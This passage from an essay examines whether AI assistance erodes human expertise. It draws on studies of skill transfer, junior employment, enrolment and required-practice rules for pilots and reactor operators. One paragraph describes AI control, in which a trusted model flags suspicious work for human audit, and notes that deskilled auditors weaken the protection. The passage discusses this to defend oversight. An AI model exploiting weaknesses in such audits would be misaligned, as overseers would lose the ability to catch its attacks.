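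Few studies have tested whether checking with AI teaches people to check without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that AI helped people while they used it, but their unaided accuracy did not measurably improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined over several weeks. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so the decline may have had another cause.

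An employer may not notice that staff are failing to learn. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was removed, and predictions based on their assisted results overestimated how well they would do alone.

### Junior jobs and computer science degrees

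Newcomers also need jobs where they can practise. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap concerns young workers in particular. Cao cites a 2025 analysis that put the relative decline at 16% and found stable employment for experienced workers in the same occupations. Cao also cites a 25% fall in new graduates hired by large technology companies from 2023 to 2024.

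Evidence from other countries makes AI's part in this less certain. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in their total number of jobs. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that other causes contributed too.

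The number of Americans studying computing is also falling. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, as Business Standard (2026) reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes lost 27%. Journalists attribute the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level jobs, but the enrolment figures don't record students' reasons. Computing was among the fastest-growing subjects until recently, so some of the fall may reverse that growth.

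None of these figures measures expertise, which would take much longer to decline. Suppose a field has 10,000 experts, and each year 400 leave and 400 newcomers who began training ten years earlier replace them. If a fifth fewer people start training from now on, the number of experts stays at 10,000 for the first ten years. If experts keep leaving at 4% a year, the field still has about 9,300 after twenty years. The numbers are invented, but they show why counting today's experts would give no early warning, and why hiring more beginners after a shortage appeared would take a decade to help.

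The fall in junior employment also has little to do with refuting errors. A firm that lets AI do its entry-level work might hire fewer beginners even if the AI made no errors. On the available evidence, automation is a more plausible threat to the supply of experts than the burden of refuting errors.

### Reasons to expect enough experts

AI may train people faster than traditional methods do. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate school admission, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy and improved by nearly one standard deviation when AI gave them feedback. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results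 in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study covered only six doctors.

Such training can produce enough experts only if learners do the work themselves and the AI's feedback is right. Feedback is easiest to get right in subjects like GRE mathematics, where the answers are known. Learning to judge whether a research result is important may take years of seeing which results hold up. People who complete the training also need jobs that let them keep using what they learned.

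Others expect people to gain judgment when AI relieves them of routine checking, and they usually cite calculators as a precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. Osano replies that students learned the basics before relying on calculators, and that calculators could do only a limited part of the work. Students still had to learn how to choose a model or write a proof because a calculator can't do either. Generative AI can attempt all of the work, and a beginner may not notice when it makes a mistake.

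The optimistic view therefore holds only if people can learn judgment without first doing much of the routine work, or if schools and employers make them do it anyway. Osano recommends making students do the routine work until they can check it themselves, and only then letting them delegate it, but considers it an open question whether judgment depends on routine practice. People would also have to spend the time they save on harder problems, but an employer might give them more AI output to approve instead.

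AI checkers could also reduce the number of experts needed. Lean has already done this for checking the steps of a formal proof, but specialists still have to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion and whether an idea is new. AI could take over those jobs only if someone noticed when it failed and if it avoided the blind spots that Catalini and colleagues warn AI systems can share.

Some plans for overseeing AI depend on human skill even when their automated monitors are good. Gan and Gan discuss AI control, an approach in which a weaker but trusted model picks out suspicious work for people to audit. Safety estimates for AI control assume that an audit will reveal any real attack. If the auditors have lost skill, the same number of audits gives less protection.

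### Required practice and the EU AI Act

Some industries require people to practise skills that would otherwise fade because of automation. Under American rules described by Gan and Gan, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take a test every year and rehearse emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days.

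There is some evidence that recent practice matters. In a study of 126 airline pilots, it was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. Another study found that pilots who relied on automation kept their control skills better than the mental skills needed for manual flight. This suggests that people who oversee AI should practise diagnosis and judgment as well as routine operations.

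Encouraging practice may not be enough. The American aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

An organisation that relies on AI to check code or research could adopt similar rules. Reviewers would check a minimum amount of work without AI and regularly take a test that mixes known errors with sound work. Anyone who did badly would work under supervision for a while. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals give doctors periods of "AI-off practice", in routine work or simulation, and keep separate records of how well they do with and without AI.

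People work more slowly when they practise without the tool, and they may miss things it would have caught. Simulation avoids the risk to patients and users if the simulated cases are realistic. In Gan and Gan's illustration, maintaining enough skill to detect half of all errors whenever the stronger checker failed would add about 15% to the organisation's costs. Practice rules preserve the skills of people who already have the job but do not bring in beginners.

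The European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to Gan and Gan, the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it.
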